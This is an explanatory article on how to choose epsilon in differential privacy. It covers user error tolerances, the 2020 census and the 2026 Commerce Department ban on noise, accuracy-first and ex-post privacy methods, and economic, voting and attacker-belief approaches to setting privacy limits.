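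The better choice depends on the error limits. If users want each band within 50 of its true value and the total only within 500, adding noise to the bands results in a privacy loss of 0.06. The sum of the noisy bands is within about 210 of the true total 95% of the time, so the publisher can use that sum as the total with no further privacy loss.

Hundreds of overlapping statistics allow too many combinations of noise levels to compare by hand, so a publisher can use optimization software to minimize the privacy loss while keeping errors within each user's limit. The software can also correlate the noise in different figures so that errors partly cancel in the sums that matter most. *Optimizing Fitness-For-Use of Differentially Private Linear Queries* (2020) is about this kind of problem for linear queries, which are weighted sums of counts. Minimizing the total error across all the figures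 is simpler, but it can give one user more accuracy than she needs and leave another with a figure he can't use.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau provided the largest test of choosing noise to meet an accuracy target. States use its redistricting data, which count people by race, ethnicity and voting age, to draw electoral districts. The bureau wanted the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area with at least 500 people to be within 5 percentage points of the counted share at least 95% of the time. In June 2021, it settled on a total ε of 19.61 for these data, with 17.14 for the tables about people and the rest for housing.

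In an area of 500 people, 5 percentage points is 25 people. Keeping the error in a single count within that limit requires an ε of only 0.12. But the census counts each person in a block, a tract, a county, a state and the nation, with several tables at each level, and the privacy losses from all these counts add up.

At an ε of 17.14, the factor e^ε is about 28 million, so the formal guarantee would allow an attacker to go from even odds to near certainty. That is the worst case across all the tables, and real attacks may achieve far less, but the bureau clearly did not choose ε for the strength of the guarantee. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the bureau picked the settings that kept the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection. The bureau had found that attackers could reconstruct individual records protected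 by swapping, its method from 1990 to 2010, which exchanges some details between records at random. Desfontaines says differential privacy kept the data most useful among the alternatives that prevented this reconstruction.

Many data users were unhappy anyway. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, recount that users thought the noise was unnecessary and would damage the data, and that the disputes led to lawsuits, including one by Alabama in 2021. Users objected partly because they had thought of census figures as facts. Redistricting and funding formulas make little allowance for any error, whether from privacy noise or from people the census missed. Triedman and colleagues also cite a survey in which economists had little tolerance for privacy noise.

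It is less clear how much accuracy users lost. Triedman and colleagues cite research that found differential privacy reduced accuracy less than swapping did. Desfontaines says the 2020 figures were less accurate than those for 2010, when the bureau used swapping. The answer probably depends on how much swapping one assumes. But the bureau published details of the new noise, so users could see a kind of error that had been hidden under swapping.

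### Why did the Commerce Department ban noise?

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce prohibited two of its agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, from adding noise to any statistical product. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the department's order, makes coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or using ranges, the preferred way to protect people. The agencies may use suppression, which means withholding figures, only as a last resort.

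The order's stated primary aims are accuracy and objectivity. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. In a statement quoted in NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" for undermining confidence in the figures. NPR asked her for specific examples and got no response.

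The argument about trust has some merit. A census table does users little good if they refuse to believe it, however carefully a statistician has calibrated the noise. Rounding is also easy to explain. But it adds error too, moving a count by up to 50 when rounding to the nearest 100. Laplace noise at ε = 0.06 stays within about the same limit 95% of the time, and rounding has no formal privacy guarantee.

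Dwork et al. (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, expect the ban to make statistics less useful, weaken privacy protection, or both. They also accuse the administration of acting for political reasons, citing a think tank's complaint that differential privacy would prevent anyone from using the census to determine individuals' citizenship.

They illustrate the privacy problem with a county that has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The law forbids the agency to publish an exact figure for any one business, so it publishes only totals for pairs of businesses. It reports 32 employees in the two breweries, 28 in South Bend's two businesses, and 20 in the two publicly owned businesses, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Adding the first and third totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend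 business once. Subtracting the 28 employees in South Bend leaves 24, so the totals together reveal that the North Bend brewery has exactly 12 employees.

Suppression has similar weaknesses. Triedman and colleagues describe an attack on Wikipedia statistics that list a page's views in a country only if the number exceeds a threshold. To learn where someone lives, an attacker chooses a rarely viewed page and has bots view it from every country until each count is exactly at the threshold. The attacker then emails the person a link to the page. If she opens it, the page appears only in her country's statistics.

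Leaving out small numbers also distorts totals. Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023), in *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, used phone records to estimate how many people fled a battle in Afghanistan and an earthquake in Rwanda. Their method adds noise to the number of trips between each pair of regions, then drops results below a threshold. Dropping these results made every estimate of total migration too low. Adding more noise made the totals more accurate because it raised more of the small numbers above the threshold.

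The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published the same page-view data with and without random noise. The version without noise rounds a page's daily views in each country up to the next 100 and omits pages with 1,000 views or fewer. The other version uses differential privacy, with noise that stays within about 36 views 95% of the time, and includes pages with noisy counts as low as 90. Users of the noisy version get smaller errors and can study many pages that are missing from the rounded one.

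The Census Bureau expects a similar loss of detail, acknowledging that coarsening and suppression can reduce what it publishes, especially about small areas and groups. It has also decided that the ban covers swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), a user of the data, notes that the bureau originally developed noise methods to publish more about smaller places. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that he was "pretty sure" most political mapmakers would find the coarsened redistricting data unusable.

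The bureau's leaders have since tried to reassure users, telling a statistics conference in August that they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). But officials conceded that the rule will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Both statements can be true if a product continues with fewer tables or with data only for larger geographic areas.

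The order does not apply to AI developers, and the department could revoke it before the 2030 census. The more useful lesson for developers may be that the bureau met its accuracy target and still failed to convince many of its users. A target of 5 percentage points for the largest group is little help to a demographer who studies a small minority or a town of 300 people.

### Can data users say how much error they can accept?

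An error limit is useful only if users understand it. The Wikimedia Foundation experimented to find noise settings that would keep daily error rates below thresholds it had set beforehand. Triedman and colleagues then watched 15 experienced data analysts work with the noisy and rounded versions of the data. The analysts had documentation that explained the likely error, but most knew little about differential privacy.

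In the first task, the analysts had to find the most viewed page on a particular day and give a 95% interval for its true number of views. Fourteen of the 15 could do this, because the documentation stated the margin for a single figure.

In the second task, analysts had to give an interval for the page's average daily views over ten days. Only three correctly explained how averaging changes the error. With differential privacy, the daily errors are independent and partly cancel, so the margin shrinks by a factor of √10, from about 36 views to about 11. With rounded data, averaging isn't guaranteed to reduce the error, because every figure could be too high by a similar amount. Several analysts thought averaging would increase the error, and one compared it to compound interest.

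The analysts in the study were not asked to name an error limit, but their mistakes suggest what could go wrong if a publisher asked users for one. Someone who needs a ten-day average accurate to within 11 views might demand that each daily figure be within 11, which would require roughly three times the necessary ε. An analyst who thinks errors accumulate might ask for even more accuracy. A publisher would do better to ask users what they want to calculate, then work out the limits for the individual figures itself.

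The analysts' needs also depended on the question they were studying. They already treated page views as rough, and one said that failing to correct for redirects could change the figures by up to 25%. For popular pages, the privacy noise hardly mattered. But an analyst who studies rarely viewed pages cared about the difference between 1 view and 50, and a typical error of even 20 views would hide much of it.

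The noisy data were more accurate than the rounded data and were the only version with a formal privacy guarantee. Some analysts also suspected, wrongly, that the noisy data must be less private because they were more useful. Users who believe this might accept more error than they need to because they think it protects someone. Fifteen participants are too few to establish how common such mistakes are, but all of them worked with data and had the documentation in front of them.

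Kohli and colleagues test whether the noise would change a decision, instead of asking for an error limit in people or trips. In one simulation, they use phone records from about 7 million people in Afghanistan to model the spread of a disease. Officials in the model impose restrictions wherever the estimated share of infected people exceeds 20%. The table compares decisions based on the noisy data with those based on the original data.

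| ε | Same decision, by province | Same decision, by district |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90–98% | 64–83% |
| 0.5 | 96–99% | 72–91% |
| 1.0 | 97–99% | 77–91% |

At ε = 0.1, the median error in the province data was 6 trips, or about 2.5%. That error would be reasonable to accept for decisions about provinces. Districts are smaller, though, and the same ε would change between 17% and 36% of the decisions about them. Raising ε to 1 would help, but making the decisions by province would help more.

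A publisher could run such a test before choosing ε. Users would try their analyses on public or invented data with several levels of noise, and note the level at which their conclusions begin to change. Because the test does not involve the private data, it uses none of the privacy budget. The Census Bureau plans a related exercise for its coarsened figures. It intends to release a demonstration product in mid-2027 so that users can comment before it settles the methods for the 2030 census.

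## What if the right noise level depends on the answer?

A tolerance stated as a percentage ties the noise to the very count that the publisher is trying to protect.

Suppose a user can accept an error above 2% no more than 5% of the time. For a count of 3,000, 2% is 60, which requires an ε of ln(20)/60, or 0.05. For a count of 150, 2% is only 3, which requires an ε of 1.

| True count | 2% of the count | ε needed | Highest certainty for an attacker starting from 50% |
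|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 600 | 0.005 | 50.1% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 0.05 | 51.2% |
| 150 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 10 | 99.995% |

A developer who calculated ε this way and published it would reveal the count, since anyone could divide 150 by ε. Rounding ε to 0.05 would still place the count between about 2,700 and 3,300. Keeping ε secret doesn't help if the page gives a margin of error, because anyone who knows the margin is 2% of the count can work out that a margin of 60 means a count of 3,000.

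The developer could instead use an ε of 1 for every count, which is enough for counts as small as 150. But the count of 3,000 needs only a twentieth of that. Accuracy-first methods try to avoid this excess by searching for the smallest sufficient ε without leaking the answer.

### Paying only for the last answer

Ligett, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy First*, introduced a guarantee for such searches, called ex-post privacy, in which ε depends on the result. For a procedure M and a result o, they define the privacy loss as the largest value, over all pairs of neighbouring datasets D and D′, of

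ln( P[M(D) = o] / P[M(D′) = o] ).

The procedure satisfies ex-post privacy if the loss for each possible result o never exceeds a stated bound ε(o). Once a result is published, its bound limits an attacker in the usual way. If that bound is 0.08, an attacker who started from even odds can become at most 52% confident.

Their method, noise reduction, works as follows for the 2% tolerance:

1. The publisher chooses a rising list of ε values and draws the noise for all of them at once, using the recipe of Koufogiannis and colleagues that builds each rougher answer from a more accurate one.
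2. The publisher releases the roughest answer.
3. If the 95% margin of error is more than 2% of that answer, the publisher releases the next answer, which has less noise, and tests again.
4. The publisher stops at the first answer that passes.

With a true count of 3,000 and an ε that starts at 0.01 and doubles each time, a run might look like this:

| ε | 95% margin | Published answer | 2% of the answer | Passes? |
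|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 3,130 | 63 | No |
| 0.02 | 150 | 2,964 | 59 | No |
| 0.04 | 75 | 2,981 | 60 | No |
| 0.08 | 37 | 3,008 | 60 | Yes |

The first three answers are the fourth with more randomness added, so the total privacy loss is 0.08. Unlike the search by Islam and colleagues, this search uses only published numbers in its test, so the publisher can also reveal the ε at which it stopped.

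If the publisher drew fresh noise each time, the losses would add up to 0.15. A count of 150 would take four more doublings, for a total ε of 1.28 with noise reduction and 2.55 with fresh noise.

| Method | ε for a count of 3,000 | ε for a count of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, which leaks the count | 0.05 | 1 |
| Noise reduction, ε doubles at each step | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Fresh noise, ε doubles at each step | 0.15 | 2.55 |
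| Noise reduction, ε rises 5% at each step | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| Fresh noise, ε rises 5% at each step | 0.9 | 21 |

With noise reduction, small steps don't increase the total privacy loss, so the search can end very close to the smallest sufficient ε. With fresh noise, small steps make the total very large because the ε of every step adds up. If ε grows by a factor r at each step, the search can overshoot the smallest sufficient ε by a factor of up to r, and the sum of all the steps is up to r/(r − 1) times the last one. The total can therefore reach r²/(r − 1) times the smallest sufficient ε. Doubling ε at each step minimizes this bound, at 4 times the smallest sufficient ε.

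A publisher can use a similar approach for a page with a fixed list of counts. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (Rogers, Samorodnitsky and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, iReduct, which starts with heavy noise on every count and removes noise only from those that are not yet accurate enough. The publisher has to choose the list in advance. If the list is too long, the privacy budget runs out before every count is accurate enough, and if it is too short, some of the budget goes unused.

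### When the test needs private data

A publisher who adds noise to a count knows the noise distribution, so they can check how accurate the noisy count is likely to be without looking at the data again. A statistical model is harder to check because the developer has to test its predictions on real records. If those records are private, even reporting that a version failed the test reveals something about them.

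Ligett and colleagues handle this by adding noise to the test. Their algorithm adds Laplace noise once to the pass mark and fresh Laplace noise to each model's score, then reports only which model passed first. Testing uses a fixed amount of ε, however many models fail, and the total privacy loss is that amount plus the ε of the last model. Running more tests with the same reliability requires a larger fixed amount, but this amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

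One experiment used 77 features to predict the popularity of Twitter posts, with 100,000 records. The table shows the average privacy loss over 80 trials, expressed as the factor e^ε, for two limits on how much worse the model could be than the best one without noise.

| Permitted extra error | e^ε with noise reduction | e^ε with fresh noise and doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 495 |
| 0.075 | 4.65 | 56.6 |

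At the stricter limit, an attacker starting from even odds could reach 91% certainty with noise reduction and 99.8% with fresh noise. Noise reduction is a large improvement, but 91% is still weak protection. Most of the privacy loss came from testing the models rather than releasing them. Ligett and colleagues attribute this partly to a cautious assumption about how much one person's data could change a score.

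They also compared noise reduction with calculating ε from a mathematical guarantee of the model's accuracy, as a publisher would normally do for a count. The calculation did far worse, because such guarantees for models cover the worst possible dataset and so require a much larger ε than most datasets need. A search is therefore more useful for models than for simple counts.

### The Brownian mechanism

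Gaussian noise often suits models and long lists of overlapping counts better than Laplace noise does. *Brownian Noise Reduction* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Brownian mechanism, which extends noise reduction to Gaussian noise.

Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose displacement from its starting point after time t follows a Gaussian distribution with variance t. The publisher simulates a path that starts at the true statistic and first releases its position at a late time, when it is probably far from that statistic. To reduce the noise, the publisher releases an earlier position on the same path. Each later position equals an earlier one plus independent random steps, so again only the most accurate answer counts towards the privacy loss.

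Gaussian noise already needs a δ above zero, and the search adds a complication, because it might happen to stop at a point where the loss is unusually high. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore prove bounds that hold at every point on the path at once, except with probability δ. One of them is

ε(t) = (Δ₂/t)(Δ₂/2 + b) + Δ₂a, where 2ab = ln(1/δ).

The publisher chooses a and b in advance to make the bound tightest near the noise level where the search will probably stop. For a single count with an error within 60 and δ at one in a million, the best a and b give an ε of about 0.17. Laplace noise gives an ε of only 0.05, so the Brownian mechanism is a poor choice for one count.

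Whitehouse and colleagues compared the Brownian mechanism with Laplace noise reduction on models with 38 and 77 features, using 10,000 records and 1,000 runs for each. The search stopped when a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, fell to 0.41 for one task and 0.025 for the other. For both tasks, the Brownian mechanism had a lower median privacy loss and varied less between runs. With Laplace noise, many runs reached the target only at a high ε. However, the Brownian mechanism gives a weaker guarantee, because its privacy bound can fail with probability δ, while the Laplace bound always holds.

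They also reduced the privacy loss from testing. In their version, the noise on the pass mark shrinks as the search goes on, so stopping early adds little privacy loss. The total privacy loss is at most twice the ε of the final model. With the Brownian mechanism, this test gave a much lower median privacy loss than a test with a fixed ε of 0.5, although the results varied more.

### Searching among other private algorithms

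Noise reduction works when the publisher adds noise to a finished result. But developers usually train private neural networks by adding noise at every training step, and they can't simply subtract some of it afterwards. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) presents a search method that works with any differentially private algorithm.

The developer lists candidate algorithms, each with its own ε, and draws one secret random number k. The search runs each candidate with probability e^(−εk) and publishes the best result. "Best" can mean the lowest ε among the results that are accurate enough. If the published result comes from a candidate with privacy level ε, the total privacy loss is 2ε + ε′, where ε′ is a small extra amount that the developer chooses. Candidates with a much higher ε may also have run, but they add nothing to the total.

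This works because the same k applies to every candidate. Removing Ana's data can change the chance that a rival beats the winner by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the rival's own. Raising k by one makes the search less likely to run that rival by a factor of exactly e^ε. A change of one in k therefore offsets Ana's effect on all the rivals together, and adds ε′ to the privacy loss. The winner's own result adds ε, and the change in k adds another ε because it also affects the winner's chance of running.

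Ghazi and colleagues compared their search with the other methods on a problem much like the 2% count. They wanted to estimate the number of users in as many discussion threads as possible, each to within 10%, with a total ε of 10. The table gives the average number of threads answered for the smallest of their artificial datasets, which had 8,000 samples spread over 300 threads.

| Method | Laplace noise (δ = 0) | Gaussian noise (δ = 0.000001) |
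|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise at each step | 14.8 | 17.2 |
| Noise reduction | 2.2 | 28.6 (Brownian) |
| Search by Ghazi and colleagues | 20.4 | 6.7 |

The Brownian mechanism did best overall, but Laplace noise reduction did surprisingly badly. In this test, ε rose by a factor of √2 at each step, so fresh noise should have used about 3.4 times as much of the privacy budget as noise reduction. Noise reduction probably did worse than expected because its runs stopped too late. Its answers were within 10% of the true count 99.9% of the time, compared with 91% for fresh noise, so they were more accurate than they had to be. A poor stopping rule can cancel out all the privacy benefit of noise reduction.

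In three model-training tasks, the new search met the accuracy targets at lower average ε values than doubling with fresh noise did (0.28, 0.32 and 0.23, compared with 0.55, 0.38 and 0.54).

### How later processing can break the guarantee

An ordinary differential privacy guarantee still holds after any later processing that does not use the raw data. In *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026) found that this is not true of probabilistic ex-post privacy, the definition that Whitehouse and colleagues used for the Brownian mechanism. That definition allows the privacy loss to exceed the reported ε with probability at most δ.

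Their proof builds on an earlier counterexample by Sebastian Meiser. A simpler counterexample has three possible results, A, B and C. The developer reports a δ of 1% and an ε of 0.69, which allows a ratio of 2.

| Result | Chance with Ana's data | Chance without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | No limit |
| B | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| C | 59% | 80% | 0.74 |
| A or B, merged | 41% | 20% | 2.05 |

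Before rounding, only A exceeds the permitted ratio, and it occurs 1% of the time, so the claim is correct. If the developer rounds the results so that A and B look the same, the merged result exceeds the permitted ratio and occurs 41% of the time.

Ana is hardly worse off in this example, since 2.05 is barely above 2 and merging results cannot give an attacker new information. The ordinary definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy still holds, because 41% is exactly 2 × 20% + 1%. But the developer's statement about how often the loss exceeds 0.69 is now false. A developer who defined privacy by such a statement would have to recheck the guarantee after every rounding or reformatting.

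Räisä and colleagues checked the other definitions too.

| Ex-post definition | Survives later processing? | Covers the Brownian mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure (Ligett and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Probabilistic (Whitehouse and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Approximate (Ghazi and colleagues) | Unknown | Yes |
| Rényi (Räisä and colleagues; Ghazi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

The pure definition has a δ of zero, so the Laplace example with the count of 3,000 is safe. For Gaussian noise, Räisä and colleagues propose a definition based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Ghazi and colleagues proposed the same definition independently. It treats the reported ε as part of the published result, so the guarantee also covers anything that ε reveals. For every pair of neighbours D and D′, it requires

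E[ e^((1−α)ε) × (p(y, ε) / p′(y, ε))^α ] ≤ 1.

Here y is the published figure, p and p′ are the probabilities (or densities) of the pair (y, ε) under D and D′, and E is the average over the results that D′ would produce. The publisher chooses α > 1. Probabilistic ex-post privacy measures only how often the loss is too high. The Rényi version averages over all results and gives large ratios extra weight, so merging two results can't push the average above the limit.

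An ε under this definition isn't directly comparable with an ordinary ε. To convert it to an approximate ex-post guarantee, a publisher adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). With α at 20 and δ at one in 100,000, this term is 0.61, so a Rényi ε of 0.01 becomes 0.62.

Räisä and colleagues tested the method on census records of about 45,000 adults. They used the Brownian mechanism to generate artificial records, trained a classifier on them, and checked its accuracy on real people whose data they had not used to generate the records. Each person was in only one of these two groups, so the total privacy loss was the larger of the two groups' losses, not their sum. The target accuracy was 82.5%, and the classifier reached 82.9% when the artificial records contained no privacy noise.

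Over 50 runs, the search generally stopped at a low ε with an accuracy close to the target. But the test was also noisy, so the accepted classifiers actually exceeded the target on the test group only about 60% of the time with one kind of test and 40% with another. A data user who needs a firm minimum accuracy would have to set the target above that minimum.

They also adapted an image classifier using 50 training pictures for each of ten categories, starting at an ε of 1.5. The search again reached its target, and keeping the validation pictures private made little difference to the final accuracy. The privacy figures leave out the privacy loss from choosing the training settings, as is common in this research.

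### What can a developer promise in advance?

An ex-post guarantee can be true and still offer no protection. Räisä and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset half the time and nothing the other half. This algorithm satisfies ex-post privacy if it reports an infinite ε in the first case and zero in the second. Ligett and colleagues' algorithm also releases the exact model, with an infinite ε, if no noisy model is accurate enough.

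Setting a maximum ε closes the gap. If the search can never return an ε above 1, for example, the whole procedure satisfies ordinary differential privacy at an ε of 1. This holds for the pure definition, and Räisä and colleagues prove an equivalent result for their definition. The developer can then promise people the maximum before the search and tell them the actual ε afterwards.

With a ceiling, some figures will miss the accuracy target. In the doubling example, a ceiling of 1.28 means that counts below about 117 almost never meet the 2% tolerance. A count of zero can never meet it, because 2% of zero allows no error. In such cases, the developer can publish the last noisy answer and state that its margin is about 2 people. Withholding the figure would not reduce the privacy loss, because the announcement that it missed the target also depends on the last answer.

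Percentage tolerances also make the smallest groups lose the most privacy. The ε for people with a rare diagnosis, shared by 150 contributors, is 20 times the ε for people with a diagnosis shared by 3,000. People with rare diagnoses often have the most reason to worry about exposure.

Asking for an error within "2% or 20 people, whichever is larger" avoids this. Because the allowed error is never below 20 people, no count needs an ε above ln(20)/20, or about 0.15, so the developer could skip the search and publish every count at 0.15. A search would lower the ε for the count of 3,000 to about 0.05, but that only reduces an attacker's highest certainty from 53.7% to 51.2%. For a single count, skipping the search is probably better. A search is more worthwhile for a trained model, or when the developer can use the ε it saves on other figures.

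People usually decide whether to contribute their data before anyone runs the search, so they can base that decision only on the ceiling. Räisä and colleagues warn that the distribution of the actual ε depends on the private data, so describing it can leak information. A developer who wants to reassure people that ε is usually much lower than the ceiling could instead estimate a typical ε from invented data, but should still ask them whether they would accept the ceiling.

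## How much privacy loss do the people in the data accept?

Few people could judge whether an ε of 0.1 is acceptable, but many more could name the harm they fear if a secret got out, such as a higher insurance premium or a lost job. In *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) set an upper limit on ε by asking how much money would make the risk of such harms worthwhile.

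### The price of taking part

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to join a dataset whose owner will publish a count of people with her diagnosis. She fears that an insurer will conclude she has it and charge her $500 more. If she thinks there is a 1% chance of this happening even if she stays out, because the insurer might hear about it elsewhere, then her expected cost without joining, E, is $5.

Taking part can raise this cost only by changing which figure the owner publishes. The model assumes that the insurer would react to any given figure in the same way whether or not her record was behind it. Her record can raise the probability of each figure by a factor of at most e^ε, so the probability of the premium increase rises by at most that factor too. Her expected cost therefore rises by at most

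(e^ε − 1) × E,

and a payment of c covers the increase as long as

ε ≤ ln(1 + c/E).

If E is $5 and the payment is 50 cents, the limit is ln(1.1), or about 0.095. The chance of the premium increase then rises from 1% to at most 1.1%.

The first four columns below come from examples by Hsu and colleagues. The last two show the largest ε that 50 cents would justify and the resulting margin of error for a count of people.

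| Feared event | Cost | Chance without taking part | E | Largest ε for $0.50 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer learns that someone smokes | $1,274 | 20% | $254.80 | 0.002 | 1,530 people |
| An employer sees a graduate's grades | $12,500 | 0.1% | $12.50 | 0.04 | 76 people |
| Someone's movie ratings become public | $2,500 | 0.01% | $0.25 | 1.1 | 3 people |
| Someone unmasks an anonymous account | $100,000 | 0.001% | $1 | 0.41 | 7 people |

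Unmasking a dissident costs almost 80 times as much as a smoker's higher premium, yet the model allows an ε about 200 times as large, because ε limits the relative increase in a risk, and a tiny risk stays tiny after a modest relative increase. The result depends heavily on the guess that the chance of unmasking is 1 in 100,000. If it were 1 in 1,000, E would be $100 and the limit on ε would fall to 0.005.

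The model also fails if the attacker can see who took part. Hsu and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows that John Doe is in a study but doesn't know whether the study covers cancer patients or healthy people. Even a very noisy count of cancer patients would reveal which, so John would have been safer staying out.

Some people may refuse any payment. In *Using Participants' Utility Functions to Compare Versions of Differential Privacy*, Kohli and Tschantz (2023) show that this can be rational for someone who considers one outcome infinitely worse than losing any amount of money. The formula can also set the payment too high. At ε = 6 and E = $5, it gives about $2,000, four times what Ana would lose if the insurer were certain to find out.

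Hsu and colleagues would pay everyone the same amount, based on the largest E. If the payment were too low for people with sensitive diagnoses, they would drop out and bias the count. Paying them more than others would reveal who they are.

### Where the two limits meet

Data users' error tolerances set a lower limit on ε, and the payment sets an upper limit. The table assumes that E is $5 for everyone and that the dataset has 10,000 contributors, all of whom receive the payment.

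| Largest acceptable error, at 95% | ε needed | Payment per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 0.06 | $0.31 | $3,100 |
| 25 people | 0.12 | $0.64 | $6,400 |
| 10 people | 0.30 | $1.75 | $17,500 |

At 50 cents per person, any ε between 0.06 and 0.095 satisfies both the contributors and a research team that can accept an error of 50. No ε satisfies both the contributors and a hospital that needs the count within 10, because the smallest error available at that price is about 31 people. The hospital could pay the extra $1.25 per person or accept the larger error.

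A ceiling on ε also determines how small a group can be before its count becomes too inaccurate. Suppose users want each count within 5% of its true value with 95% probability, and ε may not exceed 0.1. For a group of n people, the permitted error is 0.05n, so the formula for Laplace noise requires

ln(20) / (0.05n) ≤ 0.1,

which gives an n of at least 600. Publishing more counts raises the minimum, for the same reasons that 20 counts needed a larger ε than one.

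| What the page reports | Smallest group with a 5% error at a total ε of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One count | 600 people |
| 20 categories that do not overlap, all within 5% | 1,200 people |
| 20 counts that may overlap, all within 5% | 24,000 people |

The developer can't drop groups whose true counts fall below these minimums, because a missing group would reveal that its count was below the minimum. It can safely drop groups whose noisy counts are too low, or publish every noisy count with its margin of 30 people and let readers decide.

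In *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy*, Ghazarian, Zheng and Rakovski (2024) suggest giving small groups a slightly larger share of the privacy budget, so that noise doesn't make research on minorities useless. A group of 150 would need more than a slight increase, because a 5% error requires an ε of 0.40. At E = $5, that means a payment of $2.45, and people with a rare diagnosis may well have a higher E. Combining several rare diagnoses into one category would often be fairer to them.

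Adding noise can reduce the total a study should pay people for the risk to their privacy, even if the study has more participants. Hsu and colleagues compare two ways to use movie-rating data to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, what share of people have some property. They calculate that a study without noise needs at least 115 people. They assume that it exposes one participant in 500 and that each exposed person loses $2,500, so it should pay everyone $5, or $575 in total. The study with noise has about 20,000 participants, but the risk to each is so small that the payments total about $42. These figures leave out recruitment and people's time, which would probably make the larger study far more expensive.

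In another example, they have records of only 1,000 students and conclude that a private study with the same accuracy is impossible. The study fails their test because they use a very cautious bound on sampling error, and it would fail even without noise. They allow $10 of expected harm per student, which with an E of $12.50 permits an ε of 0.59. At that level, the noise would stay within about half a percentage point 95% of the time.

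### Who should set the ceiling?

One option, proposed in *Epsilon Voting* (Kohli and Laskowski, 2018), is a vote in which each contributor names a preferred ε and a fixed rule combines the answers. Suppose five people ask for 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 2. The average is 0.53, but the last person could raise it to 2.1 by asking for 10 instead. The median is 0.1 either way, so that person can't change it by exaggerating.

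The median still gives two of the five less protection than they wanted, and they may be the ones a loss of privacy would harm most. Taking the lowest vote would protect them, but a single vote of zero would block publication. The votes may also be sensitive, so the result of a small vote could need noise too. Voters also have to understand the question, and *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which people struggled to reason about probabilistic risks.

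Giving each person their own ε avoids outvoting anyone. In a method that Zach Jorgensen and colleagues proposed in 2015, the publisher picks an overall level t and includes each person who wants a smaller ε with probability

(e^ε − 1) / (e^t − 1).

People who accept a privacy loss of t or more are always included. If t is 0.30, someone with a limit of 0.095 has a 29% chance of being counted, and the uncertainty about whether they were counted gives them the additional protection. Leaving people out also makes the count too low. If 604 of the 1,204 people with Ana's diagnosis accept 0.30 and the other 600 choose 0.095, the expected count is about 775. Giving more weight to the cautious people who were included would correct the count, but would also increase their influence on the result and require more noise.

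A person's choice of ε can also reveal private information. Suppose 10% of contributors have a diagnosis, and 80% of them choose the strict setting, compared with 20% of everyone else. Anyone who learns that Ana chose the strict setting can raise their estimate that she has the diagnosis from 10% to 31%. That multiplies the odds by 4, the most a published statistic could do at an ε of 1.4. The developer would have to keep individual settings as confidential as the diagnoses.

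Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, leave the decision to the publisher but have it state its limits in terms of what an attacker may come to believe. If an attacker suspects with probability p that someone is in the dataset, and the publisher will let that probability grow by a factor of at most r, then

ε = ln( (1 − p) / (1/r − p) ).

For each level of suspicion p that an attacker might start with, the publisher sets a limit r on how much it may grow, then uses the smallest resulting ε. In one example, a healthcare provider publishes counts of cancer patients. An attacker's low suspicion may rise to at most 10%, and a higher one may at most triple. The strictest limit is for an attacker who starts at 3.3%, which gives an ε of 1.17.

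That ceiling would easily satisfy the hospital, with a margin of about 3 people. But the rule puts no effective limit on attackers whose suspicion starts above 33%, because a suspicion that high can't triple. At ε = 1.17, someone who starts at 50% could reach 76%. If the publisher also required that a suspicion starting at 50% never rise above 55%, ε would have to fall to 0.20.

The calculation doesn't use the private data, so the publisher can reveal both the limits and the resulting ε. But it assumes that an attacker can't learn anything about other people's records from one person's record, which may be false for relatives or people who message each other.

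### Choosing ε from the risks within a dataset

In *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023) let the publisher look at the data before choosing ε. Each person's risk score is the amount the statistic would change without them plus the average size of the noise. The publisher then picks the largest ε at which the lowest score is at least, say, 90% of the highest.

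In one example, one of three patients has a disease and the publisher wants to release the number of cases. At ε = 1, the patients' scores are 1, 1 and 2, so the sick patient stands out. At ε = 0.1, they are 10, 10 and 11, so the lower score is 91% of the higher one. For a count like this, that ratio is always 1/(1 + ε), so the 90% rule requires an ε of at most 0.11.

For other statistics, the ε that the rule gives depends on the data, so it can leak information, as it did with percentage tolerances. Suppose a developer publishes a total of incomes, each capped at $1 million, and the lowest income is zero. The 90% rule gives an ε of 1.11 if the highest income is $100,000 and 0.11 if it is $1 million.

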